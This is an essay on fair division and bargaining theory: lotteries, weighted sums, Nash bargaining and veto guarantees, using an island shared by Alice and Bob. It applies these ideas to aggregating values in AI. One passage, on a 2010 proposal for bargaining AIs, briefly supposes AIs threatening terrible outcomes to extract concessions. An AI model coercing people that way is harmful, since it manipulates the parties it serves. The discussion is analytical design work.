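Suppose Alice and Bob inherit an island. She wants to farm all of it, he wants all of it to stay forest, and each values every additional acre as much as the last. They toss a fair coin, Alice wins, and she clears the forest. Now suppose that instead of tossing a coin, Alice hired guards, took the island and cleared the forest. The island ends up as the same farmland either way, so if Bob cares only about how much forest there is, he is equally badly off in both cases.

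The charge against a lottery over whose values rule is that its result is an imposition on the loser. If Alice wins, her values govern everything and Bob's count for nothing, and the coin toss changes only how this came about. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) discusses a similar idea from the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who thinks that people whom nobody subordinates are free from "rule by a will other than one's own". Bob is under such rule whether Alice gained power by a coin toss or by using guards.

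A fair procedure can make the imposition on the loser hard to see. Before the toss, Alice and Bob each have an expected share of half the island, but that figure is an average of two results in which one person has everything. Afterwards nobody has half, yet Alice can still cite the figure whenever Bob complains. We might call this a hidden imposition, which describes the result without accusing anyone of cheating.

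The charge is based on comparing results, but how each result came about also matters. The guards did Bob a wrong that he did not suffer in the coin toss. How much that difference matters depends on what Bob agreed to, what Alice can truthfully tell him now, and whether he will ever get another chance.

### The same charge against the weighted sum

The charge that the result is imposed on the loser doesn't depend on chance. If Alice and Bob build an agent that gives her utility a weight of 0.501 and his a weight of 0.499, it will farm the whole island, as Alice wants. By choosing those weights, they chose who would rule, just as they would have by giving Alice the deeds to the island.

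The imposition on the loser is harder to see with a weighted sum than with a coin toss. Everyone knows that a toss has a loser, but a weight of 0.499 looks like almost half the influence. Bob also had a one-in-two chance of winning with the coin and has none once the weights are fixed. Alice can't justify the result by its efficiency either. Moulin points out in *Cardinal Welfarism* that using all the resources for one person's benefit is typically efficient, even though it is the most unfair distribution there is.

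Not every weighted sum imposes on a loser. When Alice and Bob divided a cake, a pie and a pot of tea, a wide range of weights gave each of them something. A lottery over whose values rule would have imposed on the loser, because the winner would have taken all three.

### Did the loser agree?

Bob's agreement is the most obvious difference between the coin and the guards, but some lotteries go ahead without the losers' agreement. Elster notes that a group may adopt a lottery unanimously or by majority vote, and that a public agency may adopt one for other people. A divorcing couple who toss a coin for custody of their children have both accepted the lottery, but when a group votes to hold a draw, the decision to hold it is already an imposition on anyone who was outvoted.

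Consent also counts for more if refusing was a real option. If Bob could have refused and kept half the island, he lost because he chose to gamble a secure half for a chance at the whole. If the guards would have come had he refused, his consent counts for little, like that of the staple maker that accepted poor odds because it feared a war. We can't tell from the odds which of these happened, since the coin could be fair in either case.

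He must also have understood what he was accepting. Anyone who tosses a coin for an island knows that he may end up with none of it. Someone who accepts a weight of 0.499 may think he has secured nearly half, and if so, he has not agreed to the risk of getting nothing.

### What can the winner tell the loser?

Sometimes nobody can ask the parties beforehand. In *Good reasons for losers*, Spiekermann (2022) considers what the person who ran the lottery can then say to the loser. He argues that the odds must be fair and that the person must also be able to say truthfully, "you could easily have won".

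In one of his examples, two fifty-year-olds have equal claims to something they can't share. The person deciding could toss a coin, or he could look up the numbers they were given in a lottery for university places when they first applied, and favour whoever had the lower one. Everyone has forgotten the numbers, so as far as anyone knows the odds are even. But with a lower number, the loser would have studied in a different city, made different friends and become a rather different man. Telling him he could easily have won is not very convincing, because the man who would have won is not much like him.

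A stranger example gives the good to the first claimant if his parents conceived him on an even date, and to the second if they didn't. If the parents had conceived a child on another day, that child would almost certainly have had different genes, and Spiekermann assumes he would have been a different person. So if the first claimant loses, he could never have won, but if the second loses, he could have won without being any different himself.

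Spiekermann draws four conditions from such cases. The same person must have been able to win, a small change must have been enough to reverse the result, and the loser must closely resemble the person he would have been as the winner. The lottery must also be designed so that this resemblance is equally close whichever party loses. The reversal has to come from correctly using the same procedure, so a win that would have required a mistake or a change in the rules doesn't count.

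A coin toss for the island meets all these conditions, but the weighted sum does not. With weights of 0.501 and 0.499, Bob could have won only through an error or different weights, and Spiekermann rules out both. The nearly equal weights therefore don't show that Bob came close to winning, even though an error in the third decimal place would have given him the island. So Alice can tell Bob something after a toss that she can't tell him after a weighted sum.

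If everything goes to whoever needs fewer resources to satisfy, how much the result is an imposition on the loser depends on why he lost. If Bob lost because the soil turned out to suit crops better than trees, he could have won on different soil without being any different. If he lost because what he wants is always expensive, Alice can tell him only that he would have won if he had wanted something else. Spiekermann compares this reason to a Republican telling his former partner, a Democratic activist, that they would have been a great couple without her politics. The reason is especially poor when the draw was supposed to settle whose values would rule.

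Elster thinks such differences don't matter, because one random event anywhere in the process is enough. The philosopher Johann Frick, whom Spiekermann quotes, argues that a buyer has no reason to prefer a ticket in a truly random draw to a scratch card with the same odds, even though the card's result is already fixed. Spiekermann replies that the buyer could easily have picked another card. He contrasts this with a vaccine that saves all but 1,000 of a million children. Those 1,000 have genes that make it fatal, and nobody has time to find out who they are. As far as anyone knows, each child has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from the vaccine, but it could never have saved the children who die.

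Frick seems right about what a ticket is worth to its buyer. If Spiekermann is also right, he is asking a different question, about what we can honestly say to someone after he has lost. That question matters to Bob, who has to live with the result.

Spiekermann, like most writers on lotteries, assumes that the parties can't divide the good, or that dividing it would do too much harm. "You could easily have won" explains why one person lost and not the other, but it doesn't explain why anyone had to lose everything, which Bob will ask if they could have divided the island. But Bob needs to object to more than losing the coin toss, because Spiekermann denies that people may veto an arrangement merely because they lost under it. Such a veto would rule out too many worthwhile risks.

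### People without a ticket

Carol rents a cottage on the island and had no part in the toss. It settled only whose plans she would live under, and nobody can tell her she could easily have won. *Drawing Lots*, a history of the practice among the ancient Greeks, observes that lots "drew a line around the community". People inside that line were equal and interchangeable, but outsiders had no chance.

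The legal scholar Akhil Reed Amar proposed electing legislators by drawing one ballot at random in each district. In *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting* (1984), he calls deciding who belongs in the pool one of the most problematic stages of most lotteries. This is simple in his own scheme, because everyone who votes is in the pool, but he thinks it might be necessary to discard ballots for candidates with less than about 1 per cent of the vote, so that people don't all vote for themselves. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, considers a threshold of 10 per cent to keep out options that only a few "crackpots" support. Either threshold would take away some people's chance of winning to protect everyone else.

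Carol's complaint is that she had no say, which would also be true if Alice and Bob had divided the island down the middle instead of flipping a coin. Adding her to the draw would be fairer to her because it would give her a chance, but it would also add one more loser on whom the result is imposed. In a draw among a million people who all want different things, each has one chance in a million, and 999,999 of them end up living under somebody else's values.

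### One draw or many

Under Amar's scheme, a candidate's chance of winning a district's seat equals their share of the vote there, so a candidate with 40 per cent of the vote has a 40 per cent chance. The scheme works very differently from the toss for the island because it fills many seats. If a party has 5 per cent support in every district of a 100-seat legislature, Amar calculates that it will win between two and eight seats about 90 per cent of the time. It has less than a 0.6 per cent chance of winning none, and about a 4 in 100,000 chance of winning none in two elections running.

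The draws also recur, so even a popular legislator will sometimes lose, and over time each group in a district gets a turn holding the seat. Amar thinks this gives a local majority a reason to treat the minority better, because the minority may soon be in power.

He rejects the same method for choosing a governor because an eccentric governor could paralyse the state, while one eccentric among fifty legislators can't do serious harm. He also argues that no single person can represent a cross-section of the voters. A lottery over whose values rule is like a lottery for governor, except that a governor eventually faces another election.

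However, a share of the seats doesn't guarantee a share of the results. Amar wants his legislature to pass laws by majority vote, so a party with 40 of the 100 seats could lose every vote. He expects legislators to listen to minority colleagues more than voters listen to minority neighbours, but he can't guarantee it. A legislature of farmers and foresters that decided what happens to each acre by majority rule could still fell the whole forest.

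Saunders would use lottery voting for the decisions themselves. Each person votes for an option, and one randomly chosen vote decides the outcome. In his example, three-quarters of a society care only about material wealth, and a quarter will pay for beauty and a clean environment. They face four decisions in which these aims conflict. Under majority rule, the larger group wins all four. On average, the smaller group wins two if each decision is made by coin toss, which is more than its share, and one under lottery voting, which is its proportional share.

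The smaller group could still lose all four decisions, with a probability of 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 32 per cent. The chance that it loses twenty in a row is about 0.3 per cent. Saunders accepts that an unlucky group may lose every time, because it has given up a claim to proportionate results in return for proportionate chances. Even after a run of losses, the group still has a real chance of winning the next vote, whereas for Bob there is no next vote.

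Amar and Saunders disagree about whether anyone should settle single issues this way. Amar objects that the losers could bring the same proposal back the next day. He thinks banning this would be foolish, because circumstances change, and it would be hard to say how different a proposal must be to count as new. Saunders suggests that when people vote on a policy, they could also choose how long to protect it from challenge. Each voter would have to weigh the risk of being stuck with a policy he dislikes against the wish to protect one he likes.

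Alice and Bob could agree before the toss that the winner will rule for only ten years. If Bob lost, he would have another chance later, and Alice would have a reason to treat him well in the meantime. Permanent rule would remove both of these protections. It would also remove any chance to correct a mistake, and it would bind people who never agreed to the toss, such as Bob's grandchildren.

Saunders limits his case for lottery voting in ways that exclude most lotteries in which the winner permanently takes everything. He thinks lottery voting suits groups whose members trust each other and have little at stake, such as friends choosing a restaurant. It is worth using only when the same minority would otherwise keep losing and no option is "objectively terrible".

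Fixed terms don't always help either, because one winner can do something the next can't undo. If Alice wins the first ten years and fells the trees, Bob may win the next ten and have nothing to preserve. For a resource like this, it is better to hold a separate draw for each area than for each period.

### Splitting the draw

Alice and Bob could mark out 100 equal plots and toss a separate coin for each. Bob's expected share is still half the island, but the separate tosses change how far his actual share is likely to be from half, as measured by the standard deviation.

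With one toss, he gets either nothing or the whole island. Both results are half an island away from the average, so the standard deviation is 50 percentage points. With a separate toss for each of 100 plots, good luck on some plots tends to offset bad luck on others. Each plot has a variance, the square of the standard deviation, of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Because the tosses are independent, the variances add up to 25. The standard deviation is the square root of 25, which is 5 plots, or 5 percentage points. For n plots it is 50/√n percentage points.

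| Separate draws | Expected share | Standard deviation | Chance that one party gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 points | certain |
| 4 | 50% | 25 points | 1 in 8 |
| 25 | 50% | 10 points | about 1 in 17 million |
| 100 | 50% | 5 points | less than 1 in a billion billion billion |

With 100 draws, Bob gets between 40 and 60 plots about 96 per cent of the time. Each draw is as fair as the single toss was, and he is almost certain to keep a large part of the forest.

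Resource-linear parties value a half-chance of the island as much as half of it, so they lose nothing in expectation by splitting the draw. Cautious parties gain from splitting it. If Bob's utility is the square root of his share, a single toss for the whole island is worth 0.5 to him, 100 separate tosses for a hundredth each are worth about 0.706, and a guaranteed half is worth about 0.707. Splitting the draw is therefore the safer choice if Alice and Bob aren't sure how cautious they are, and someone who wants a single draw has to give a further reason for it.

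One such reason is a threshold, as when Dai's paperclip and staple makers each need 60 per cent of the universe. If they drew lots separately for each of 100 equal parts, each would have less than a 3 per cent chance of getting enough, compared with 50 per cent in a single draw for the whole. Saunders describes a more ordinary case, in which voters would rather spend a lot on a project or nothing at all than approve a budget too small to finish it, so a compromise may satisfy nobody.

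Economies of scale are another reason. One large farm or forest may be worth more than the same area in scattered plots, and parties with linear utility will accept a single toss for the whole even if keeping it together adds only 5 per cent to its value. One of them is then certain to end up with nothing. Anyone who thinks imposition is bad in itself can reasonably ask whether so small a gain justifies that.

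Separate draws can also produce what Saunders calls an "inconsistent patchwork". He sees a trade-off between giving every group some of what it wants and the consistency of letting one group decide everything. He proposes putting two measures into a single vote if each is pointless without the other, and voting separately on the rest.

The same remedy works for the island. If a farm or a forest needs ten adjoining plots to be useful, Alice and Bob should toss for ten blocks of ten. The standard deviation of each person's share is then about 16 percentage points, and the chance that one of them gets everything is 1 in 512. A threshold therefore justifies a single draw only if it is more than half of the resource, or close enough to half that an uneven division would leave someone below it.

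As the number of draws rises, the result approaches an even split, and the parties may decide to split evenly without tossing coins. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017), in *Fair mixing*, study rules for choosing a mixture of outcomes by vote when each voter either likes or dislikes each outcome. One of their rules, a variant of random dictatorship, guarantees any group of like-minded voters influence in proportion to its size. If the mixture is a division of land or money, each group can have its influence without a lottery.

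### Living beside what you reject

So far, Bob has cared only about how much forest there is. Suppose instead that Alice wants the island for dogfights, and that Bob thinks dogfighting is monstrous wherever it happens. If they split the island, Bob gets half of it as forest, but dogfights take place on the other half. The split does not fully impose on him, because his values govern his own half, but they have no influence on Alice's. Splitting also guarantees that there will be dogfighting, whereas a single coin toss for the whole island leaves a chance that there will be none.

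Whether the toss is better for Bob than an even split depends on how he judges the amount of dogfighting. Suppose an island of forest is worth 1 to him and an island of dogfights is worth −1. If both values are proportional to area, a toss is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0 to him, and an even split is also worth 0, so he has no reason to prefer either.

But he might think that any amount of dogfighting is as bad as an island full of it. The toss is still worth 0 to him, while the split is worth 0.5 for his forest and −1 for the dogfights, or −0.5 in total. He should then prefer the toss, which gives him an even chance of an island with no dogfights. Tossing for 100 separate plots would be nearly as bad for him as the split, since Alice is almost certain to win at least one. If he thinks instead that half an island of dogfights is less than half as bad as a whole one, he should prefer the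 split.

Saunders would have a court remove options that violate people's rights before anyone draws a vote. That works in a society whose courts both sides accept, but Alice and Bob have no such court, and they disagree about whether dogfighting is terrible.

Like Carol, the dogs were not given a ticket. If the number of fights depends on how much land Alice has, the expected number is the same with a single toss, 100 tosses or an even split. Bob's preference for the single toss must therefore rest on the value of a chance of no fights at all, not on the expected number of dogs it saves.

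## Does a deterministic compromise serve both parties better than a lottery?

If Alice and Bob have only a cake to divide and both are resource-linear, meaning that twice as much cake is worth twice as much to them, they value a fair coin toss for the whole cake as much as an even split. If either of them is even slightly risk-averse, some fixed split is better for both than the toss.

If Bob's utility is the square root of his share, a fair coin toss for the whole cake is worth 0.5 to him. A guaranteed quarter of the cake is worth the same, because the square root of 0.25 is 0.5. If Alice has the same tastes, they could throw away half the cake, take a quarter each and be no worse off than with the toss. If they keep all of it, any split that gives each of them more than a quarter is better for both than the toss.

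The table shows the certain share that a party would value as much as a fair toss, for different values of relative curvature η. The last column shows how much of the cake two parties with that η could waste before the toss became the better choice.

| Utility from a share x | Certain share worth a fair toss | Cake they could waste |
|---|---|---|
| x² (increasing returns) | 71% | none |
| x (linear, η = 0) | 50% | none |
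| η = 0.01 | 49.7% | 0.7% |
| η = 0.1 | 46% | 7% |
| √x (η = 0.5) | 25% | 50% |

Both parties can prefer a certain split to a fair coin toss for everything even if only one of them is risk-averse. Suppose Alice's utility is linear in resources and Bob's is the square root of his share. Alice prefers any certain share above a half to the toss, and Bob prefers any above a quarter, so both would rather give Alice 60% and Bob 40%.

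The top row describes someone who prefers gambling. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Brian Tomasik imagines an agent who thinks that the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. This agent would rather have a 50 per cent chance of all the available matter than half of it for certain, because half the matter makes a brain only a quarter as valuable. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. Two such agents would both prefer the toss, as Dai's paperclip and staple makers would. But if Alice is like this and Bob has square-root utility, she needs 71 per cent of the cake to do as well as she would from the toss and he needs 25 per cent, which leaves about 4 per cent to share. A 73/27 split is therefore better for both than a toss.

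### An option that both parties like

Even parties who aren't averse to risk do better with a compromise than a lottery if the compromise is worth more to each of them than the lottery's expected value. Suppose coffee grows well under the trees on the island that Alice wants to farm and Bob wants to keep as forest, and that planting it among the trees everywhere would be worth 0.8 to each of them, where 1 is the value of having their own way and 0 is the value of the other having theirs. A fair coin toss over who rules has an expected value of 0.5 for each, which is 0.3 less than the compromise.

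Changing the odds can't make both Alice and Bob prefer a toss to the coffee. Alice prefers the toss only if her chance of winning is above 0.8, but Bob's chance is then below 0.2, so he prefers the coffee. As with other shared uses, the weighted sum chooses the coffee as long as Alice's weight is between 0.2 and 0.8, so here it does better than the toss.

On this scale, the two parties' expected utilities from a toss add up to 1, whatever the odds. If any available option gives them a total above 1, every toss in which both have a chance is off the Pareto frontier. For example, a toss that gives Alice a 90 per cent chance is worth 0.9 to her and 0.1 to Bob. She would refuse to swap it for coffee on the whole island, but they could farm half the island and plant coffee on the other half. If their utilities are proportional to area, that is worth 0.9 to her and 0.4 to him.

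### Is a random leader far from the frontier?

This test helps settle an exchange between Ngo and one of his readers. Ngo favours viewing agents as coalitions whose members keep separate aims and bargain over what to do. The reader objected that such a coalition would be unstable, because its members might pick a leader at random and let the leader decide everything. Ngo replied that randomly choosing a leader is "very far from the Pareto frontier".

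Ngo is right about the island, where the coffee gives a total of 1.6, and about the cake, the pie and the pot of tea, which Alice and Bob value differently. But he is wrong about a single cake that two resource-linear parties want. No division of it gives a total above 1, so every toss is on the frontier.

That cake was Ngo's own example against the weighted sum, so his two objections are strongest in different cases. The weighted sum gives everything to one party when the frontier is straight, but choosing a leader at random then wastes nothing. Random choice is wasteful when the frontier bends well outwards, but the weighted sum can then find a compromise. Between these cases, when the parties have an η of about 0.01, the sum is still extremely sensitive to the weights, but a coin toss loses them less than 1 per cent of the cake.

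Ngo accepted that coalitions are unstable in a sense, as countries are when they fall into dictatorship. But he thought that countries without dictators tend to overtake those with them, which would give compromise an advantage in the long run. By that reasoning, a coalition has the advantage only if its members can achieve more together than a single leader would achieve for them on average.

### Compromise instead of a contest

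Tomasik compares compromise with a fight in which the winner takes everything. In his example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering of wild animals, even if that means losing most wild habitats. Both are racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, and each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. Winning is worth 100 to either side and losing is worth 0, so the fight has an expected value of 50 for each.

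The two sides could agree to remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that large animals don't depend on. They could also keep some examples of everything and build lifelike robot animals that don't suffer. Tomasik supposes that this compromise would guarantee each side a value of about 60, for a total of 120 instead of 100. As with the coffee, the total rises because each side gives up what it values least.

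Tomasik's other examples involve a different kind of gain. Two bull seals that fight over a harem of 100 cows could avoid injury by splitting them evenly, but they could also avoid it by letting chance decide who gets all 100. Avoiding injury is therefore a reason to agree to either a split or a lottery, and only the availability of better options favours a compromise over a lottery.

Tomasik would set each side's share by its chance of winning if they fought. He accepts that this favours the powerful ("might makes right", as he puts it) and sees no way around it. The method also requires the sides to agree on those chances. If the ecologists and the welfarists are each 70 per cent sure of winning, each side expects 70 from the contest and refuses a deal worth 60. He suggests that this kind of overconfidence is one reason opposing charities don't drop their campaigns and give the money to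 a cause they both support.

### A lottery as the fallback

A 2010 proposal for building an AI that represents a whole group keeps the lottery but tries to make its result irrelevant. The designers would create a separate AI for each member, with that member's utility function, and set a date on which one of these AIs, drawn at random, would take over. Until then the AIs would negotiate, and the designers would help them enforce their agreements. If they all reached a deal, the winner of the draw would carry it out, so it wouldn't matter which AI won.

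On the island, Alice's AI and Bob's AI would each expect a utility of 0.5 from the draw. They would agree on the coffee, so the draw would not affect the outcome. They would also agree to split a cake if their utilities were square-root. If their utilities were linear, no deal would be better for both than the draw, so they might leave the cake to chance and one of them would get nothing.

Others in the discussion objected that members with a lot of power might refuse to give it up for an equal chance. The proposer answered that the chances could be unequal, since the main idea was to combine people's values by supervised bargaining. Others also objected that members might exaggerate what they want, and that an AI might threaten to do something terrible unless the others gave way. To prevent such threats, the proposer suggested that each AI should treat any outcome worse than the draw as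 exactly as good as the draw. Threatening it would then be pointless, but the AI also wouldn't try to avoid outcomes that really were worse.

### The Nash product

Negotiators who agree that a compromise is better than a draw still have to choose one. With the cake and square-root utilities, every split between 25/75 and 75/25 beats the toss. The best-known rule for choosing is the Nash bargaining solution. It takes each party's gain over a fallback point, which is what that party gets without an agreement, and picks the outcome with the highest product of gains.

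To give the parties different weights, we raise each gain to the power of that party's weight. If Alice and Bob are resource-linear and both get nothing without a deal, the product is

x^w · (1 − x)^(1−w).

The weighted product xʷ(1 − x)¹⁻ʷ is highest where its logarithm, w · ln x + (1 − w) · ln(1 − x), stops rising. This happens when w/x = (1 − w)/(1 − x), which gives x = w, so a weight of 0.501 gives Alice 50.1 per cent of the cake. Maximising the product for parties with linear utility gives the same split as maximising the weighted sum for parties with logarithmic utility.

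Maximizing the product doesn't require a common scale either. If we multiply all of Bob's utilities by ten, the product for every division is also multiplied by ten, so the best division stays the same.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply this rule to someone who is unsure which moral theory is true. They treat the theories as the parties and the person's degree of belief in each as its weight. They prove that the rule gives the same expected utilities as a random dictator if there are only two options, the theories disagree about which is better, and the fallback is the worst result for each. For Alice and Bob, on a straight frontier, the Nash compromise is worth the same to each of them as a draw that Alice wins with probability w.

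In one of the paper's examples, a third option is worth 0.7 to each side, and both the Nash rule and the weighted sum pick it for any weight between 0.3 and 0.7. The two rules differ only when the weights are more lopsided. On the island, with a weight of 0.9 for Alice, the weighted sum is highest when she farms the whole island. The Nash product is highest when they farm half the island and plant coffee on the rest, which is worth 0.9 to her and 0.4 to Bob.

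### Garrabrant's argument for the product

Garrabrant defends the product by showing that it meets two ideals that people usually think are opposed. The utilitarian wants the highest weighted average of everyone's utilities, and the egalitarian wants the highest possible utility for whoever has the least. Both need a common scale, and one person with an odd scale can distort the result of either. In Garrabrant's Sesame Street examples, the utilitarian gives Cookie Monster nearly everything if each cookie gives him an enormous amount of utility. The egalitarian spends nearly everything on Oscar the Grouch if nothing can raise his utility above a tiny fraction of a unit.

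Garrabrant takes the weights and the fallback as given, and assumes that everyone can gain something and that the parties may randomise. He then proves that there is a set of units in which the utilitarian and the egalitarian agree:

1. Find the outcome with the highest Nash product and choose units in which everyone's utility there is 1.
2. Suppose some other outcome had a weighted average above 1. We could then mix a tiny chance of it into the chosen outcome. Near 1, a small change in a utility is almost equal to the change in its logarithm, so the weighted average of the logarithms would rise, and the product with it. But the product is already as high as it can be. No outcome can therefore have an average above 1, and the utilitarian is satisfied.
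3. If anyone could have more than 1 without leaving somebody else below 1, the average would be above 1. Nobody can, so the egalitarian is satisfied too.

We can try this on the cake, with a weight of 0.6 and a share x for Alice. To make both utilities equal 1 at the 60/40 split, we measure Alice's as x/0.6 and Bob's as (1 − x)/0.4. The weighted average is then 0.6 · x/0.6 + 0.4 · (1 − x)/0.4, which equals 1 for every division. The utilitarian is equally satisfied with all of them, so on a straight frontier only the egalitarian part of the argument gives a reason to choose the 60/40 split.

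Garrabrant corrected one claim after a reader questioned it. With three or more people, though not with two, several outcomes may meet both ideals if the egalitarian considers only the lowest utility. There is only one such outcome if everyone must also end up with the same utility.

The argument's units may seem unjustified, since we can choose them only after we know the answer. A utilitarian who thinks he can compare Alice's pleasure with Bob's already has a scale and has no reason to switch to this one. The argument is more persuasive to parties who have no agreed scale and would otherwise have to invent one.

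We can use the same units to compare the compromise with a lottery. Suppose Alice's best outcome is worth M to her, and losing a draw would leave her at her fallback of 0. A draw that she wins with probability w is worth w · M to her. Her best outcome has a weighted average of at least w · M, provided that it leaves nobody below their fallback, and no outcome has a weighted average above 1. So the draw is worth at most 1 to her, while the compromise is worth exactly 1. The same reasoning holds for Bob, so neither of them does worse in expectation under the Nash compromise than under a draw with the same weights. Bogomolnaia, Holzman and Moulin note in *On guarantees, vetoes, and random dictators* that bargaining theorists call the equal-weight version of this property mid-point domination.

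However, the Nash outcome may itself be a lottery. The paperclip and staple makers can't share, so they reach the highest product by tossing a coin. Even when the parties can share, the product depends only on expected utilities, so it is the same for a fair coin toss for the cake as for an even split if Alice and Bob are resource-linear.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this indifference against the rule. In their example, James wants to split his donations between fighting poverty and improving animal welfare because he doesn't know which does more good. They doubt that people like James would be just as happy to flip a coin and give everything to one cause. Alice and Bob have more reason than James to be indifferent, because each of them values the two arrangements equally. But anyone who objects to leaving one of them with nothing must rule out the coin toss separately.

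### The fallback and the menu

The division that maximizes the product depends heavily on what happens without a deal. Suppose Alice and Bob are resource-linear and have equal weights, and that without a deal she would get 0.6 of the cake and he would get 0.2, with the rest wasted. The product is highest when each keeps that amount and they share the remaining 0.2 equally, so Alice gets 0.7. If she can credibly threaten to leave him with nothing, the amount to share rises to 0.4 and her portion rises to 0.8, even though she never carries out the threat.

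When the parties are moral theories, nobody can observe what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates for this fallback, including each theory's worst outcome, a random dictator and doing nothing, but find none of them clearly right.

In one example, Abdullah awards grants and isn't sure whether animals matter morally or only humans do. Giving cash to poor people scores 10 on either view. Leaflets promoting veganism score 20 if animals matter and 0 if only humans do, while eradicating a disease scores 15 and 9 respectively. The worst scores are 10 if animals matter and 0 if only humans do. If the two views have equal weight, eradicating the disease has the largest product of gains over those scores.

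Then somebody applies for money to inject rats with random chemicals in the hope of curing migraines. That scores −50 if animals matter and 0 if they don't. Abdullah would never fund it, but if the fallback is the worst available score on each view, the application lowers the fallback from 10 to −50 on the view that animals matter. The gains from eradicating the disease are now 65 and 9, with a product of 585, while the gains from the cash are 60 and 10, with a product of 600, so the cash wins instead. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt recommend ignoring options off the Pareto frontier when setting the fallback, which restores the original result.

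The rule's result also depends on how many decisions the parties make at once. If Alice and Bob bargain separately over the cake, the pie and the tea with equal weights, they split each one evenly and both end up with 0.5. If they bargain over all three together, the product is highest when Alice gets the cake and a third of the pie and Bob gets the tea and the rest of the pie, which leaves each of them with 0.7.

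Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this as a serious defect, because nobody can consider every decision in life together and any smaller grouping is arbitrary. A weighted sum doesn't have this problem if the decisions are independent. Partly for this reason, they tentatively prefer a version of the weighted sum for moral uncertainty. Two parties writing a single agreement have a reason, because of this defect, to include as many decisions in the agreement as possible.

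### Side payments

Maximizing the Nash product can also miss large gains if the parties forget that they can pay each other. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* gives an example in which Alice and Bob must split 100 tokens. Alice can exchange each token for a cent, and Bob can exchange each for $10 million. The Nash product gives them 50 tokens each, so Alice gets 50 cents and Bob gets $500 million. If Bob took all the tokens and paid Alice a million dollars, both would be much better off.

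Maximizing the product doesn't account for this because the result doesn't depend on the units of each party's utility. It is the same whether Bob gets far more out of each token or merely uses bigger numbers. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* points out that the mistake was to leave payments out of the options. Once Alice and Bob can transfer money, they should produce as much as possible and then bargain over it. If both value money linearly and get nothing without a deal, equal weights give them $500 million each.

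One reader of the example objected that an equal division is unfair to Bob because it gives him no credit for his good exchange rate on the tokens. The essay's author replied that Bob was just lucky to have that rate, and that the billion dollars depended equally on both of them agreeing. The author added that if Bob had paid to get the rate, he should recover his costs first. Another reader thought that a purely selfish Alice shouldn't hold out for more than a dollar, the most she could make from the tokens herself. Maximizing the product can't settle this dispute, because its equal weights already assume that neither has a better claim.

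Side payments help only if the parties have something to pay with. If the cake is all that Alice and Bob own or want, they have nothing to offer each other.

### Counting the options that each party likes less

A newer rule avoids the fallback. Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, score each policy for each party by the share of all possible policies that the party likes no better. They then choose the policy whose lower score is highest. If Alice and Bob must divide a cake without waste, a division that gives Alice 30 per cent of the cake scores 30 per cent for her and 70 per cent for him. The rule therefore selects an even split, whatever their attitudes to risk.

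Echenique and Núñez also describe a procedure, the "multimatum", that leads two parties to this compromise even if the person who sets it up doesn't know what the parties want. Alice proposes a set of policies. Bob either picks one from it or replies with his own set, which must be at least as large, and Alice must then pick from Bob's set.

With the cake, suppose Alice offers every division that gives her at least 60 per cent. Her set covers 40 per cent of the possible divisions, and the best one for Bob gives him 40 per cent. He can do better by replying with every division that gives her at most 40 per cent, which is just as large a set. She then picks the division that gives her 40 per cent, and he gets 60. If she instead offers every division that gives her at least half, he gets half whether he accepts or replies. She can't do better, because if she demands more than half, her set is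 smaller and Bob can reply with one that suits him better. Except in unusual cases, each party gets a policy it likes at least as much as half of all possible policies.

The rule can also recommend a lottery. Echenique and Núñez consider two parties who must agree on the odds of a draw among three outcomes: Alice's favourite, Bob's favourite and a third that each values at less than half of their own favourite. An efficient draw gives the third outcome no chance, but its value to each party still affects the odds. If it is worth 0.4 to Alice and 0.1 to Bob, she gets about a 55 per cent chance of her favourite. Liking the third outcome more than Bob does increases the share of possible lotteries she would prefer to any given draw, and the rule compensates her with better odds.

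The parties must also agree on how to measure the size of a set of policies before they know which outcome that measure will produce. Echenique and Núñez prove that with a suitable measure, the rule can select any efficient outcome that gives neither party its favourite. The choice of measure therefore largely determines the compromise, as the choice of weights does in a weighted sum. The procedure works only for two parties.

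### What each party can be sure of

A party may care less about the likely result than about the worst that could happen if the other side is hostile. Bogomolnaia and colleagues ask how much protection a procedure can guarantee every party if it must treat all parties and all outcomes alike. They rank each party's outcomes from worst to best and describe a guarantee as a set of probabilities, one for each rank.

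With two parties and six outcomes, a fair coin toss to decide who chooses guarantees each party a one-in-two chance of its best outcome, but otherwise leaves it with its worst. Alternatively, each party could veto two outcomes, and a fair draw could then pick from the rest. That guarantees each party an even chance of its third- and fourth-best outcomes. Picking one of the six at random gives each party a one-in-six chance of each outcome, from its best to its worst.

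Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that improving one part of any of these guarantees means worsening another. For two parties, a guarantee is unimprovable in this sense exactly when it is symmetrical, meaning that a party's chance of its worst outcome equals its chance of its best, its chance of its second-worst equals its chance of its second-best, and so on. Which guarantee is better for a party depends on its utilities. If the six outcomes give Bob 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of a cake, the toss and the vetoes both guarantee him half a cake on average. But if his utility is the square root of his share, the toss guarantees him an expected utility of 0.5 and the vetoes guarantee him about 0.70.

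They suggest vetoes for choosing an expensive infrastructure project or making a lifetime appointment, and a random dictator for dividing time between two policies, as when two Roman consuls take turns. A permanent decision about whose values rule is more like the lifetime appointment.

They also describe a way to combine bargaining with a draw. The parties can use any bargaining procedure, as long as each can reject the result at the end and force a random choice in which every outcome is equally likely. As in the 2010 proposal, the parties bargain because they can do better than chance, and the draw protects anyone who finds the deal unacceptable.

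### Which rule do people prefer?

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people prefer the Nash product or the plain sum. They asked US adults to imagine that a local health department wanted their opinion on three proposals. Each proposal would benefit three equal-sized groups by different amounts, for example by cutting the cost of a medical visit. Participants had to choose the "best compromise".

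Suppose one proposal saves three groups $1, $101 and $101, while another saves each group $51. The first has the larger sum, $203 against $153, but the second has the larger product, 132,651 against 10,201, because one group gains only $1 under the first.

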